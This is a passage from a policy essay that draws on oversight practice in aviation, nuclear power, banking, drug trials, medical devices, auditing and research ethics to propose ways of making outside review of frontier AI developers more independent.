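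The FAA has since tried a more promising arrangement for checking finished aircraft. It stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAXs in 2019 and 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in the other weeks, so the FAA can compare Boeing's results with its own. A frontier developer could similarly ask an outside team to repeat every second validation.

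### Inspectors who work on site

Nuclear inspectors are much less dependent on the companies they inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978 and usually has at least two at each site. They work for the NRC, which recovers most of its costs from fees it charges the companies it regulates. As in the Gujarat experiment, the industry pays, but individual plants can't choose their inspectors.

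Federal rules give these resident inspectors immediate access to the plant, equivalent to a regular employee's, once they have identified themselves and met its security and safety requirements. The plant must also give them an office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. METR's "employee-like access" at Anthropic resembles the inspectors' access, but Anthropic granted it by agreement and can end it.

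The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally moves resident inspectors after no more than seven years, because an inspector who spends years at one plant may come to see its problems as normal or may like the people there. The limit gives inspectors time to learn a complicated plant, but it is longer than most frontier developers have been releasing models.

Inspectors who work on site can still miss a problem, and their agency can fail to act on it. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, resident inspectors were working on site while acid leaking from the reactor ate through about six inches of steel in its lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. In late 2001 NRC staff, worried about cracks in similar plants, drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year. The agency then agreed to let it run until February 2002, and workers found the hole in March. The NRC's inspector general later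 concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay.

Large US banks have a comparable arrangement, in which supervisors assign each bank a dedicated team of examiners who monitor it throughout the year. By law, examiners can examine all of a national bank's affairs. The examiner in charge normally moves to another bank after about five years. Charnock and colleagues note that some senior examiners must also wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

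Three large banks (Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic) failed in the spring of 2023. Politicians, bank lobbyists and the supervisors themselves put much of the blame on supervision. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Federal Reserve examiners had found many of the weaknesses, as JPMorgan's model reviewers had found the faulty spreadsheets, but had not made Silicon Valley Bank fix them in time.

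In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo argues that such failures are likely to recur even under officials who favour strict supervision. He led the Federal Reserve's work on supervision for several years, so he is partly criticising a system he helped to run. Supervisors must judge risks that a bank's accounts don't show clearly, and their superiors can't easily tell whether they are judging them well. Detailed procedures make examiners easier to manage but may discourage them from using the judgement that makes them useful. Tarullo also cites plans to cut the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff by 30%.

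A validation team could run into the same problem. If its manager measured success by the number of completed checklists, reviewers would have little reason to spend a week on an odd result that no checklist mentioned.

According to Tarullo's history of bank supervision, the main federal supervisor in the 19th century could close a national bank that broke the law, but had few milder remedies. Closing a bank would often reduce the supply of credit, so the supervisor sometimes tolerated violations instead. In 1966 Congress let supervisors order banks to stop unsafe practices and remove the officials responsible, and in 1978 it added fines. A reviewer of AI models whose only remedy is to stop an entire release may be similarly reluctant to use it. Smaller holds would help too, such as keeping one feature switched off or limiting a model to a few hundred customers.

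### Committees that see trial results first

A large drug trial may run for years, during which the company sponsoring it normally doesn't know whether patients on the new drug are doing better than the others. This is deliberate, because people who knew might treat patients differently or change the trial to favour the drug. But someone still has to notice if the drug is killing people, so sponsors of large or risky trials often appoint a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no other part in the trial.

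The committee sees *unblinded* results, which show how each treatment group is doing. After each review it recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor decides, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also stop a trial by imposing a "clinical hold".

In December 2006 such a committee advised Pfizer to end a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug on which the company had spent about $800 million. The trial had roughly 15,000 patients, half of whom took the drug. In the torcetrapib group 82 patients had died, compared with 51 in the comparison group. If the drug made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. Pfizer stopped the trial at once. Days earlier its chief executive had praised the drug to investors, apparently unaware of the results. The committee could only make recommendations, but Pfizer would have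 found it very hard to justify ignoring this one.

Committees need a stopping rule agreed in advance, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a drug has no effect and the committee checks the accumulating results five times, each time using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Committees therefore demand much stronger evidence at early reviews, often a result that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 trials.

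AI developers that keep testing a safeguard until it passes may approve one that doesn't meet their limit. Suppose a filter misses 4% of harmful requests and the developer's limit is 3%. In a test of 1,000 requests, the filter has about a 6% chance of missing 30 or fewer and passing by luck. If the developer makes trivial changes and tests it five times on new requests, the chance that it passes at least once is about 26%. A validator needs to know how many attempts there were, and the developer should decide in advance how many it will allow.

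Sponsors appoint and pay these committees, so the committees are not fully independent. Their independence comes mainly from controlling information the sponsor doesn't have. They may also be able to tell others when the sponsor gets something wrong. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. The monitoring committee told the company and the US government institute involved in the trial that the announcement might have relied on outdated data. The institute made the concern public within a day, and AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76% that week.

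A reviewer of an AI developer could use the same approach by keeping some tests secret until the developer has committed to a finding. The developer then could not adjust its filter to pass those tests or quietly drop the ones it failed.

### The breast implants that passed inspection

European regulators don't approve most medical devices themselves. For devices with more than minimal risk, the manufacturer hires a *notified body*, usually a private company that a national authority has authorised to assess devices. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lets the manufacturer sell the device throughout the EU.

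Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, obtained such certificates for its breast implants from the German company TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality procedures and documents, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. The French regulator discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

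TÜV Rheinland is one of the German inspection organisations that began by inspecting steam boilers. Its success with boilers did not protect patients from a medical manufacturer that was willing to deceive it.

The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the rules then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They had to investigate only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A French appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, but the company has maintained that it was a victim of the fraud.

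The EU's new device regulation, which took effect in 2021, closed some of these gaps. It requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and to test samples. As a rule, a lead auditor may not lead or attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and must disclose an earlier refusal, which makes it harder to keep applying until one approves.

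Fewer notified bodies also qualified under the stricter rules, so manufacturers waited a long time for certificates. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to keep existing devices on the market. A similar shortage could follow if a government suddenly required independent review of every frontier model, since far fewer people can review AI models than medical devices.

### Company accounts after Enron

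The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Challenging Enron's accounts would have put both sources of income at risk.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed several parts of the relationship between listed companies and their auditors:

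- **Appointment.** An audit committee made up of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor. It also resolves disagreements between the auditor and the company's managers.
- **Other services.** An auditor can't keep the client's books, design its financial computer systems, run its internal audit or sell it various other services. The committee must approve most of what remains.
- **Rotation.** Under SEC rules, the two senior partners who rotate off an audit after five years can't return for another five.
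- **Jobs.** A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would be a serious problem under rules like these, depending on exactly what the two companies do together.

Auditors can refuse to say that a company's accounts are fair, though they can't order it to stop trading. Listed companies need that opinion for their annual reports, so a refusal works somewhat like a hold. If an auditor finds a probable illegal act that materially affects the accounts, and managers won't deal with it, the auditor can formally report this to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the SEC, even if the auditor also resigns.

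Another rule protects auditors from quiet dismissal. A company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and describe any important disagreements with the old auditor over the previous two years. The auditor then states publicly whether that account is right. By contrast, an AI developer can stop inviting an evaluator without disclosing it.

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. The board inspects the largest firms every year and others at least once every three years. In its 2024 inspections, it found that auditors had signed their opinions without enough evidence in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

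Those figures probably overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors choose many audits because they look risky. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong, just as METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research and still find the evidence inadequate. But accounting firms have detailed standards and more than a century of experience. If they still fail to collect enough evidence this often, AI evaluators, whose files nobody currently inspects, probably do too.

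Inspectors can be compromised as well. KPMG, one of the big four audit firms, hired staff from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and obtained confidential lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG improved its files for some of those audits before the inspectors saw them. In 2019 it agreed to pay $50 million over this and over cheating on internal training exams. In aviation, Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed an inspector general's review of the 737 MAX crashes. There is no final reviewer whom everyone can trust, so the best protection is to have several bodies that can examine one another's work.

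### How well the comparison holds

A frontier developer might object that these sectors are too different to learn from. Some of the objection's three parts deserve more weight than others.

Some regulated sectors have independent review without settled standards. Accountants have such standards, and nuclear engineers largely do, but Tarullo points out that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, and supervisors have worked without an agreed answer since the 1860s. A trial monitoring committee may also have to judge a side effect that nobody expected. The lack of settled standards for AI models does rule out a simple pass mark and makes a certificate lasting several years a bad idea, but it is not a good reason to let a developer choose its reviewer or withhold documents.

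Speed is a more serious difference. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 and the FAA certified it in 2017, while a frontier developer may release several models in one year. PCAOB inspectors usually examine an audit after the company has published its accounts. If AI evaluators were inspected on the same schedule, an inspection might cover a model that the developer had already replaced. The inspection could still show whether the evaluator keeps proper records and follows up odd results, which would matter for the evaluator's next review.

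Long rotation periods don't transfer well either. If nobody stays at a developer for more than a year or two, a five-year limit never takes effect. A much shorter limit would rotate out the few people who understand the company's systems.

The largest difference between these sectors and AI is legal backing. A nuclear plant that refused to admit an inspector could lose its licence, but when an AI developer refuses an evaluator's request, the evaluator can usually only mention it in a report. Voluntary promises can't fully replace a law, even if Illinois can fine a developer for breaking promises in the developer's published framework.

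Several features need neither settled standards nor a slow product:

| Feature | Where it comes from | How an AI developer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access without warning | Nuclear plants | Let reviewers inspect live systems and logs without booking a visit |
| Outside approval of internal reviewers | Aviation after 2020 | Have a board committee approve and dismiss validators |
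| Results the developer can't see | Drug trials | Keep some tests secret until the developer has committed to its finding |
| No shopping for reviewers | EU medical devices | Disclose every evaluator approached and any who declined or objected |
| Public notice of dismissal | Company accounts | Announce when an evaluator leaves and publish its reply |
| Inspection of reviewers' files | Company accounts | Let another body examine a sample of each evaluator's work |

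Developers can adopt the first five themselves, but the sixth needs an organisation that doesn't yet exist. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Until it is created, Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for published assessments of how good the auditors are.

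Unannounced access will probably worry developers most, because an inspector could see trade secrets unrelated to the review. Charnock and colleagues describe how banking limits this risk. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators barred from joining a competitor for some time might be less likely to leak secrets than the developer's own staff, who can often change jobs freely.

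Countries can refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets. If an AI developer had a similar right without limits, it could use it to keep out the most capable evaluators.

### Safety and fairness under one reviewer

Most of these sectors don't review safety and fairness together. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors have little reason to compare groups of people, and banks usually have a separate team review fair lending.

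The clearest exception is the ethics board that approves medical research before it begins. In the United States, these institutional review boards must find that a study's risks are reasonable and that its selection of participants is equitable. Both requirements came out of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The study seriously harmed the men, and researchers had chosen them from a poor and powerless group.

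The board can reject a study on either ground, or suspend one that has started. Under the federal rules, the institution's managers can't approve a study the board has rejected. This gives the board more power than any other reviewer in this comparison except a regulator. The board needs at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution.

These boards show that one group can consider both subjects before a decision, but they are only a partial model for AI. Fairness in their work mostly concerns who bears the risks of research and who benefits, and doesn't involve measuring, for example, whether a filter makes more mistakes in Arabic than in English. Some boards are also commercial companies that researchers pay. In 2009 congressional investigators invented a surgical gel and asked for permission to test it on people. One commercial board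 approved the fictitious study, although two others had turned it down.

Medical devices are a better example of why safety and fairness belong in the same review. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate blood oxygen. In a 2020 study of US hospital patients, when the device gave a reassuring reading, a blood test showed dangerously low oxygen 11.7% of the time for Black patients and 3.6% of the time for white patients.

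FDA guidance from 2013 asked manufacturers of pulse oximeters to include people with dark skin in their tests, but in a small study two such people could be enough. A device could therefore meet the accuracy standard on average and still miss low oxygen far more often in one group. The FDA proposed larger and more varied tests in January 2025. A safety reviewer who asked for error rates by skin tone, or a fairness reviewer who understood how a missed reading could harm a patient, might have found the problem years earlier.
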